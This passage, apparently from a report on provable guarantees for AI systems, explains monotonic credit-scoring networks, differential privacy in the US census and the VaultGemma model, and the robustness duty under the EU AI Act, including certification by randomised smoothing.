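In the example, changing −50 to +50 is enough to guarantee this. Every weight that multiplies a factor or a hidden unit is then zero or positive. If p or u rises, neither of the sums inside the hidden units can fall. The function max(0, ·) never turns a larger input into a smaller output, so neither hidden unit can fall, and so the score can't fall either. This argument works for every possible applicant and any number of layers, as long as the activation functions never decrease. (For a factor such as late payments, where more is worse,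 the developer reverses its sign first.)

Reasons are now easy to calculate, because the best value of each factor is always at one end of its range. The applicant scores 675. She would have scored 800 with no late payments, or 775 with no debt, so late payments lowered her score by 125 points and debt lowered it by 100.

Researchers trained the ACAS Xu networks first and looked for proofs afterwards. With these credit scoring models, the developer only has to check the signs of the weights, and can repeat the check in moments after retraining.

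Equifax's condition is slightly looser. Turner and colleagues require the product of the weights along every path from a factor to the score to be zero or positive, so two negative weights on the same path can cancel out. They penalize violations during training, and if the trained network still breaks the condition, they increase the penalty and train again. The penalty only discourages violations, so the guarantee comes from checking the trained network. The condition also excludes some monotonic networks, because a path with a negative product doesn't matter if other paths always outweigh it.

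An earlier Equifax patent, *Optimizing neural networks for risk assessment*, describes measuring how the score responds to each factor in sample consumer data, then dropping factors or changing the number of units until the score moves in the right direction for every factor. This tests the property only on the sample, whereas the condition on the paths proves it for every consumer.

Developers can also constrain decision trees. Suppose a tree splits applicants by unused credit, giving −10 points to those below 50% and +20 to those above. Later splits within each branch could reverse this order. To prevent that, the training software can take the midpoint, 5 points, as a ceiling for every later result in the lower branch and a floor for every one in the upper branch. It also rejects splits that point the wrong way. Lenders often use boosted trees, which add up the results of many trees, and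 a sum of monotonic trees is monotonic. Two popular programs, XGBoost and LightGBM, restrict splits and limit results in this general way, according to Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*

The guarantee needs no operational design domain because it holds for any input. But it covers only what the model does with the numbers it receives, so a late payment wrongly recorded in someone's credit file lowers the score just as a real one would.

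### The companies' choice

Equifax (2018) announced that it had introduced its constrained network, NeuroDecision, to customers that March. Turner and colleagues list the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B among the legal requirements that the network is meant to meet. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors behind a credit score they used, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* (2019), an Equifax conference paper, says this implies that the factors should be logical and that consumers should be able to act on them.

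Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo took a similar view in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They fitted a network that was monotonic in six of its ten factors, and argued that all credit models should be monotonic in factors where experts expect a clear direction.

This goes further than the law requires. Under the CFPB's interpretation, a lender must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile". A lender could therefore probably use the first version of the toy network legally if its notices named the right factors. Many lenders do use less constrained models. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, reports that lenders using machine learning often rely on separate explanation tools. The duty to give reasons didn't make monotonic models compulsory,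 but it made them attractive, especially to a company that sells scores to many lenders.

### The cost in accuracy

Koklev trained boosted trees with and without monotonic constraints on five public data sets, using three programs. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. The ranges in the table cover the three programs, and a negative number means the constraint helped.

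| Data set | Cases | Constrained factors | Loss in AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German consumer credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | −0.7% to 1.9% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.7% to 13.0% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumers) | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
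| Lending Club (online loans) | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | −0.2% to 0.1% |

The constraint barely reduces predictive performance on the two largest data sets. It reduced performance considerably on the Polish data, probably because Koklev constrained 41 factors with only about 10,000 companies to learn from. The gains are less convincing than the small losses. The German test set had only 300 cases, so its gains could easily be chance, and the only statistically clear improvement was the 0.2% in the Brier score for Lending Club.

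Koklev also deliberately constrained the factors in the wrong direction. With XGBoost, the average loss in AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on the Give Me Some Credit dataset it reached 21.2%. Someone has to choose the directions, and a model is still provably monotonic if they choose the wrong ones. Koklev recommends leaving a factor such as age unconstrained unless there is good evidence that its effect runs in one direction.

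In a test supervised by the Bank of Spain, Equifax and Sabadell compared several models with logistic regression on later loans. Unconstrained boosted trees improved predictions by 3.5% and monotonic ones by 2.6%, so the constraint removed about a quarter of the gain. It did not reduce the gain for neural networks, which was 2.0% with the constraint and 1.9% without it. Equifax calculated that NeuroDecision would have cut refusals by 25% while keeping the bank's risk at an acceptable level.

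McBurnett and colleagues report that unconstrained networks did worse than NeuroDecision on later data in every comparison they had made. They offer the plausible explanation that an unconstrained network fits chance patterns in the old data, and the economy has changed by the time a lender uses it. But this doesn't seem to apply to all unconstrained models, since the most accurate model in the Sabadell test was unconstrained.

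### Accuracy, fairness and misleading reasons

A model that gives everyone 700 points is monotonic, so monotonicity can't show that a score is accurate. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) explains that it can't show fairness either, because it constrains the direction of each factor's effect, not the error rates for different groups of people. A lender can measure those error rates separately, if it chooses to. This is much easier than in aviation because errors show up quickly: between 5% and 30% of the cases in Koklev's data ended in default or bankruptcy. According to its summary of *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for unintended disparities, which probably weakens the incentive to test for them.

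Reasons can also mislead when factors are correlated. Monotonicity guarantees only that improving one factor helps if the others stay fixed, but the others often change too. Someone who opens a new credit card to increase her unused credit also adds an inquiry to her file and lowers the average age of her accounts, so her score may fall. Correlated factors can also hide a reason, for example if five measures of late payment each lower the score by a few points and none ranks among the top four. The Wells Fargo method addresses this second problem by grouping related factors into one reason. A patent application by Equifax (2022) describes extracting common factors from the inputs and training the network with a monotonic constraint. Neither approach solves the first problem, in which improving one factor worsens others.

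Even in a monotonic model, interactions between factors can keep the most effective change out of the notice. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and inquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo method uses Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change, so it assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use. A notice with two reasons therefore names late payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points, more than fixing either factor the notice names.

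Changing one factor at a time, as in the toy network, gives the right answer here. But if the 4 points applied when *either* problem was present, and the applicant had both, fixing one would change nothing, and this method would attribute the points to neither. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that works in both cases. They argue for comparing applicants with someone close to the approval line, since the notice is supposed to show where an application fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile on every factor.

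The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Koklev cites, argued in 2019 that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. A monotonic network with 56 factors, like one that McBurnett and colleagues built, is still a black box in most respects, because people can know that each factor moves the score in the right direction without knowing how much or why.

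Interpretable models also have problems. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out that rule lists and trees become hard to follow as they grow. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that even an interpretable model can show patterns that contradict financial intuition once it includes interactions. A monotonic constraint is meant to prevent some of those patterns.

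A lender can combine the two ideas. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* proposes a score that adds up a separate curve for each factor, with each constrained curve running in only one direction. The points lost on one factor then don't depend on any other, so it no longer matters whether the lender uses Shapley values or changes one factor at a time. However, the model can't learn that a short credit history matters mainly for people who use most of their credit. *findr* (2026) reports that additive models have weakened the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Some versions add a few pairwise interactions, which bring back part of the problem of dividing the lost points among factors.

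## Differential privacy as a provable answer to data protection law

Equifax could prove that its credit scores were monotonic because it restricted the weights of its networks. Developers can similarly prove a privacy guarantee by restricting how they train a model. This guarantee holds however many parameters the model has, so it is one of the few that work for large language models. It may also have legal value, because language models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data, and data protection law limits what companies may do with such details.

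### The definition

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a program publishes. Suppose D and D′ are data sets that differ in one record, and M is a program that uses randomness to compute something from them, such as a table of statistics or a trained model. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

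No output can be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's record as without it, except for a small allowance, δ, for cases in which this bound fails. If ε is 0, the output reveals nothing about anyone and is useless. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4.

Suppose an attacker thinks a certain patient's record has a 1% chance of being in a hospital's data. With ε = 2, seeing the published results can raise that estimate to at most about 7%. An attacker who starts at 50% could reach 88%.

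The simplest way to publish a count privately is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average. This hardly matters for a city of 100,000 people, but it ruins the count for a block of 12.

Privacy losses add up. If an agency publishes one table with ε = 1 and another from the same data with ε = 2, the total loss is at most ε = 3. The agency needs a privacy budget to limit the total ε across everything it publishes from the data. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) notes that the loss also grows with the number of queries under a related version of the definition.

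### Training a model privately

In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the parameters, and applies the average change. It repeats this many times. Private training adds three things:

1. **Clipping.** If one example's proposed change is larger than a fixed limit, the program shrinks it to that limit.
2. **Noise.** The program adds random noise to the sum of the changes, in proportion to the limit, to hide the contribution of any one example.
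3. **Accounting.** The developer calculates the total ε from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the share of the data in each batch. Choosing batches at random lowers the total, because an attacker can't tell which steps used a given example.

The proof applies to the training procedure, so nobody has to verify the finished model. Knowing that a developer followed certain steps is usually weak evidence of a model's properties, but here a theorem shows that the steps produce differential privacy. The drawback is that a regulator can't confirm the guarantee by examining the model, as a verifier can with the ACAS Xu networks, and would have to check the training code and records instead. A bug in the code that adds noise could void the guarantee without making the model look any different.

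### Why the Census Bureau changed its method

The Census Act bars the US Census Bureau from publishing statistics that disclose what any particular respondent reported, or anything from which someone could identify an individual's data, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021). These provisions don't specify a method or a numerical standard. Before 1990, the Bureau withheld tables about small groups, and in 2000 and 2010 it mainly swapped some details between the households that were easiest to identify.

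The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census of 309 million people, or nearly 500 per person. An attacker can combine that many tables to reconstruct individual records. Suppose one table shows that a block's two residents are a woman of 40 and a boy of 8, and another shows that they are a white person of 40 and an Asian person of 8. Together, the tables reveal that the boy is Asian, which neither shows alone.

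In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of published tables to reconstruct a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each person in the country. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could confirm from the published tables alone that every reconstructed record matched the Bureau's confidential file, which already included the swaps, except that some ages were grouped. In those blocks, 3.4 million people differed from most of their neighbours in race or ethnicity, and an attacker could infer their answers to those questions with 95% accuracy.

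Critics had disputed the Bureau's earlier claims about this experiment. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables, so an attacker couldn't know which one was right. The 2023 results resolve this objection for the 97 million people, but it may still hold for many of the other two-thirds of the population. Many of the researchers behind the 2023 results were current or former Bureau staff defending a method the Bureau had already adopted.

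### Setting the budget

The Bureau tried out its new system on several sets of demonstration data, and it raised the budget as users complained about accuracy:

| Release | ε for data on people | Largest factor (e^ε) | ε for data on housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four demonstration sets | 4.0 | 55 | 0.5 |
| Demonstration set of April 2021 | 10.3 | 30,000 | 1.9 |
| Final redistricting data | 17.14 | 28 million | 2.47 |

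The earlier values come from the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). The Census Bureau (2021) said, when it announced the final total privacy-loss budget of 19.61 in June 2021, that users had wanted better figures for small places, tribal areas, and race and ethnicity. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) had found that the system's output moved people from racially mixed areas to more uniform ones.

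Taken literally, the final budget guarantees almost no privacy. An attacker who starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right about someone could end up more than 99.99% certain. According to the Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool*, the demographer Steven Ruggles said that the inventors of differential privacy regard such a high ε as "pointless".

However, ε describes the worst case, in which an attacker makes the best possible use of every table, and real attacks may achieve much less. Abowd and colleagues report that the 2020 system defeated attacks based on reconstruction. This test result is a good reason to think the system protected people, and the proof alone would not have justified the same confidence. The budget also does not cover the exact counts the Bureau published of each state's population and of the housing units and group facilities,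 such as dormitories, in each block.

The final figures were about as accurate as those from the old swapping method. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods*, found that the errors were generally no larger than other errors in the census, though they could be substantial in places with few people. The raw counts were too noisy to use directly, and much of the accuracy came from a later step that adjusts them. A clear advantage over swapping was that the Bureau could publish the new system's code, whereas it had to keep its swapping method confidential.

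### Lawsuits and a ban

Alabama, a congressman and two voters sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy. Three judges refused to block it that June. They held that the law behind the main claim doesn't let a state sue, that any harm to the other plaintiffs was speculative before the data came out, and that the plaintiffs had waited too long after the Bureau announced its plan in 2017. The court dismissed the case in September without deciding whether the method was legal, according to Loyola Law School's *Alabama v. U.S. Dep’t of Commerce II (Raimondo)* (2021).

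America First Legal, a conservative group, brought another challenge in Florida, which was still pending in January 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026). A federal court later dismissed it because the plaintiffs had sued more than four years after the events, according to *Federal Court Dismisses Republican Challenge to 2020 Census*, a press release from Elias Law Group, whose lawyers were on the other side.

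The government then banned the method. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order in effect since 4 June, forbids the Bureau from adding noise to any statistical product. The Bureau must instead publish less detailed figures, such as rounded ones, or withhold figures as a last resort.

This rules out differential privacy, because useful statistics can't satisfy the definition without randomness. Suppose the Bureau rounds a block's population to the nearest ten, with 15 rounded up to 20. An attacker who knows of 14 residents and sees a published figure of 20 can be certain that someone else lives there.

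A Commerce spokesperson said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the statistics, according to Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Abowd, a former chief scientist at the Census Bureau, replied that the 2030 redistricting data would need a complete redesign and lose much of their detail. According to the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the order doesn't affect data the Bureau has already published, and the Bureau plans to release demonstration data for 2030 in mid-2027. The same secrecy duty has applied to swapping, a mathematical guarantee and now a ban on that guarantee, so a general duty of secrecy doesn't amount to a requirement for proof.

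### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, in 2025. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or word pieces, roughly 750 words of English.

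The training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. Batches have to be this large because the program adds noise to every parameter. With a billion parameters, the noise in one step is about 19,000 times as large as the most that one sequence can contribute. If the contributions of all 518,000 sequences pointed in the same direction, the noise would be 4% as large as their sum, but with a batch of 1,000 it would be 19 times as large. The team shortened the sequences so that each one needed less computation, which made large batches feasible.

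Privacy still costs a lot of ability. The table gives scores on four standard tests, for VaultGemma and two models without privacy guarantees:

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
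| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

VaultGemma was already small for 2025, and the largest open models now have about a thousand times as many parameters. Researchers were still using it in September 2026, when *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the factual accuracy of models' writing. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. A privacy guarantee may therefore make a model less reliable in other ways that matter to regulators.

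The team also tested for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or close matches, while every ordinary Gemma model had some. By the rule of three, this puts the rate for such samples below about three in a million. The test supports the guarantee, which also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

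The value of δ also matters. VaultGemma's training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences. A program that published one of these sequences at random would have a δ of about 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it would satisfy VaultGemma's formal guarantee. Private training doesn't leak data in this way, but a regulator who looked only at ε would not see that the guarantee permits it.

### When European law treats a model as anonymous

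The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong incentive to show that their models are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out the test. The likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining them through queries must both be "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used, taking into account all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. If a company trained a model on unlawfully processed data but then made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to its later operation.

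The EDPB gives differential privacy as an example of a technique that authorities should look for, but says that no item on its list is conclusive. It also warns that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. This is a good reason to want a proof, but neither the EDPB's opinion nor the GDPR specifies a value for the privacy parameter ε.

Choosing a value of ε would be hard because ε limits how much an attacker can learn, while the legal test concerns how likely the attacker is to succeed. Suppose a random ten-digit number appears in only one of VaultGemma's training sequences. An attacker guessing blindly has a one-in-ten-billion chance of getting it right, and the guarantee keeps that chance below one in a billion even with full access to the model, which seems insignificant. But if the attacker wants to know whether someone has a certain disease, the same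 guarantee allows their certainty to rise from 50% to 88%. The guarantee also applies to each sequence, whereas the opinion protects each person, who may appear in thousands of sequences.

In the United States, the standards agency NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in 2025. The guidelines advise considering ε together with the unit of protection, and checking the software and the security of the raw data. A proof about published results does not protect the original records from theft. The guidelines are voluntary and set no legal limit on ε.

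### Proof of deletion

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. Deleting a record from the training set doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The developer can retrain the model without the record, but this is expensive if requests keep coming. Machine unlearning is meant to get the same result more cheaply by changing the existing model.

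*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) formally defines unlearning using differential privacy. The definition compares the models that unlearning could produce with those that retraining without the data could produce. The probability of any set of outcomes must satisfy the inequality above in both directions. Unlearning is exact if ε and δ are both 0, and approximate otherwise. Certified unlearning comes with a proof that the bound holds.

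A developer can reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning by splitting the data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their outputs. A deletion request then requires retraining only one of the 20 models. But each model learns from much less data, so this design is poorly suited to large language models.

Approximate unlearning is harder to certify. For large models, comparing the two sets of possible models would take too much computation, so researchers test how well the model performs or whether known attacks can still detect the deleted data. These tests don't prove that the model meets the definition. The definition may also be too weak for the law. A differentially private model comes close to satisfying it for any one record even if the developer does nothing to remove it, because the record already had little influence. A court might not accept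 this as erasure.

Unlearning can even harm privacy. Removing some records can expose the remaining ones, and if a model becomes unusually bad at handling a deleted record, an attacker can infer that the record was in the training data. Marino and colleagues also mention fake deletion requests, which an attacker could use to manipulate a model or run up its developer's costs.

### What keeps the guarantee valid

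Most of the guarantees for aircraft and cars depend on a frozen model or an operational design domain. A privacy guarantee, by contrast, holds for every possible prompt, and the developer can compress the model or train it further on unrelated data without weakening the guarantee. The restrictions are on how the developer uses the original data.

The developer has to count every use of the data against a fixed privacy budget. If a company trains a new private model on the same records each year with ε = 2, the simple total after five years is 10, and the factor rises from 7.4 to about 22,000. Retraining uses up privacy here, whereas a retrained ACAS Xu network is easy to re-verify. Using the same data without any privacy protection is worse. Google trained VaultGemma on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models, which are public and show memorisation. VaultGemma's guarantee is still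 correct, but it can't protect a person whose details someone can extract from Gemma 2. Similarly, if a company uses private training only when it adapts an existing model, the guarantee doesn't cover the data used to train the original model.

The developer also has to choose the right unit of protection. VaultGemma's training mixture includes up to seven copies of some documents, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For seven copies of one sequence, the general bound on the factor is e^14, or about 1.2 million. If a person's address appears on hundreds of web pages, the guarantee gives that address practically no protection. Making the person the unit of protection would solve this in principle, but the developer would have to know which records concern each person, and that is rarely possible with text from the web.

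Differential privacy also doesn't stop anyone from drawing conclusions from general patterns. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* combined census data with public voter files and predicted individuals' race as accurately from the protected data as from the original. This doesn't necessarily violate the guarantee, because people's names and addresses can suggest their race whether or not they answered the census. People may still feel that an employer or insurer invades their privacy by making such a prediction.

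## The EU AI Act's robustness duty for high-risk systems

Much like European data protection law, the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives developers a reason to offer a proof, in this case of safety, but does not require one. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. High-risk systems include those that decide university admissions, judge creditworthiness or work inside medical devices. The company that develops such a system, known as the provider, must show that the system complies before selling it, but tests and documents are enough.

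### What Article 15 requires

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical thresholds, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

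*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes robustness from cybersecurity by the cause of the failure. Robustness concerns accidents, for example when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images. Cybersecurity concerns people who want the system to fail, perhaps by tampering with its training data or designing inputs that fool it. The Act requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks, probably because a provider has less control over attackers.

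The phrase "as resilient as possible" describes how resilient the system has to be but leaves open how the provider shows it, so it does not require the best available evidence. Nolte and colleagues explain that the provider may balance robustness against the Act's other requirements, taking into account the system's purpose and the state of the art.

The provider's choice of metric can hide a large drop in performance. Suppose a model looks for a disease that 20 out of 1,000 patients have. It finds 15 of the 20 on images from the old scanner but only 5 on images from a new one, with no false alarms on either. Its accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, falls only from 99.5% to 98.5%, so it looks robust. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it finds, falls from 75% to 25%. The provider makes the initial choice of metrics, but an authority could object if the provider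 declared only accuracy, because Article 15 refers to the "relevant" metrics.

The article names one kind of design, technical redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan. The runtime monitors and fallbacks in aircraft and cars fit this description well. Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act regulates whole systems, while most research on robustness concerns models. A provider with a certificate for its model would still have to assess the sensors, databases and user interface.

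A special rule applies to systems that keep learning after they go on sale. The provider must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which is known as a feedback loop. For example, a lender's model might learn only from people who received loans. If it wrongly rejects applicants from one town, it gets no data showing that they would have repaid, so retraining doesn't correct the mistake. A model that has stopped learning can cause feedback loops too, since viewers' tastes may drift towards whatever a film recommender shows them. Nolte and colleagues think the general duty of accuracy may cover such cases.

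The Act allows systems that keep learning, while the aviation authorities plan to start with frozen models. A guarantee that lasts as a system learns would have to come from the training procedure, as with differential privacy, or from a fixed constraint, such as Equifax's rule about the signs of weights.

### Who checks, and when

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks until the remaining ("residual") risk is acceptable. The provider must first define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", then test the system against them before selling it. These thresholds are the closest the Act comes to a numerical risk bound, but the provider chooses them. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias and loss of privacy.

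For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider also carries out the final assessment itself. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently come under the rules for outside assessors, known as notified bodies (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows that product's assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body.

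The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Changes that a system makes by learning don't count if the provider described them in advance. A provider can therefore avoid repeated assessments by limiting what the system may learn, which could also make a guarantee easier to give.

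None of these requirements apply yet. The 2026 regulation known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late standards were a main reason for the delay. Aircraft, cars and now machinery fall largely outside Article 15 because the EU plans to put similar requirements into the safety rules for those products.

A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. This can discourage providers from improving robustness, because one that replaces an old model with a more robust one may have to meet all the requirements, while a competitor that keeps its old model remains exempt.

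### How standards could add a demand for proof

The Act leaves the details to technical standards, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission can cite it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume the provider meets the requirements the standard covers.

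A standard could therefore require proof even though Article 15 doesn't. For example, a standard for small control networks could require a proof that no input in the operating range produces an output above a limit. But standards are voluntary, so providers of large models who couldn't produce the proof could offer other evidence and do without the presumption of conformity. Providers of biometric systems would have a stronger reason to produce it, because they can avoid assessment by a notified body only if they apply the relevant standards.

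The standards are also late, as the Commission originally wanted them by April 2025. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among the experts over working methods, participation and governance. In October 2025, the standards bodies asked for a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

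The first standard appeared in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reports. It covers quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work rather than how well its model performs. It became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité in Luxembourg, listed drafts on risk management, cybersecurity, bias, data sets and the evaluation of computer vision. None of the major drafts listed has "robustness" in its title, although part 2 of the draft "trustworthiness framework", listed there as "Transparency", has been titled "Accuracy and robustness" elsewhere.

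The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. It provides a methodology but leaves others to decide which property to prove, for which inputs, and when a proof is necessary. Following it would bring a presumption of conformity only if the Commission cited it or a European standard that incorporated it.

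Authorities could also come to expect proof without a new standard. The Act requires providers to take the state of the art into account, and Teichmann argues that the acceptable residual risk should therefore shrink as techniques improve. A verifier can now check many properties of a small network in seconds. If such checks became normal practice, an authority could reasonably ask why a provider hadn't run them.

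### Randomised smoothing

A provider with a large image classifier can't usually prove much about it with an exact verifier. It could instead use randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method turns any classifier into a new one that is slower but comes with a guarantee:

1. Make many copies of the image, perhaps 100,000, and add random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
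2. Run the original classifier on every copy and take a majority vote.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower bound, p, on the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer for a random noisy copy.
4. If p is more than one half, calculate the radius r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than z standard deviations above its centre, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation.

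Changing the image by less than r cannot alter the majority answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which range from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, r is 0.64 when p = 0.9 and 1.16 when p = 0.99.

The guarantee works because changing the image by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, all the copies classified differently lie beyond a straight boundary, and the cloud moves directly towards it. The winning answer's share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half if d is less than r.

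This argument doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it works for models far too large for a verifier. The guarantee is statistical because p is estimated from a sample, and Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate for each image.

The computing required is a serious drawback. A classifier that handles 1,000 images a second needs 100 seconds to certify one image with 100,000 copies, which is much too slow for a car. Using fewer copies limits the radius. If every vote agrees, 1,000 copies give a radius of at most 2.5σ and 100,000 copies give at most 3.8σ, so a hundred times as much computing makes the largest possible radius only about 50% bigger.

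The provider can't simply increase σ either, because too much noise hides what is in the picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, meaning that the classifier was right on 49% of the test images and no change smaller than 0.5 could alter those answers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised the figure to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. The best ordinary classifiers were about 90% accurate by then, but had no guarantee. To get the certificate, a provider would therefore have to add a second large model and a voting step, and accept more mistakes than an ordinary classifier makes.

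### What a small radius leaves out

A radius of 0.5 is tiny. The table compares it with some changes to a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values:

| Change to the photograph | Size | Multiple of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Every colour value changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file | 1.5 | 3 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| The whole photograph gets brighter by 5% of the full range | 19 | 39 |
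| A black patch of 20 by 20 pixels turns white | 35 | 69 |

The certificate covers none of these changes. The classifier might handle all of them correctly, but the provider hasn't proved that it does. An attacker can also put a sticker on a road sign, which changes the image much more than the certificate allows.

The Act is meant to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a stable answer can still be harmful. A face recognition system could consistently misidentify people from one ethnic group and have a strong robustness certificate for every wrong answer. Many high-risk systems also don't use images, and for a model that ranks job applications, it is hard to say which changes to a CV should count as small.

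Stability can be the wrong property to guarantee. An early tumour might appear on a greyscale scan as a spot of 3 by 3 pixels, each brighter by 10% of the full range, which is a change of size 0.3. If the classifier labels the scan without the spot as healthy, with a certified radius of 0.5, it provably labels the scan with the spot as healthy too. A provider that increased the radius to impress a regulator could make the system miss larger tumours.

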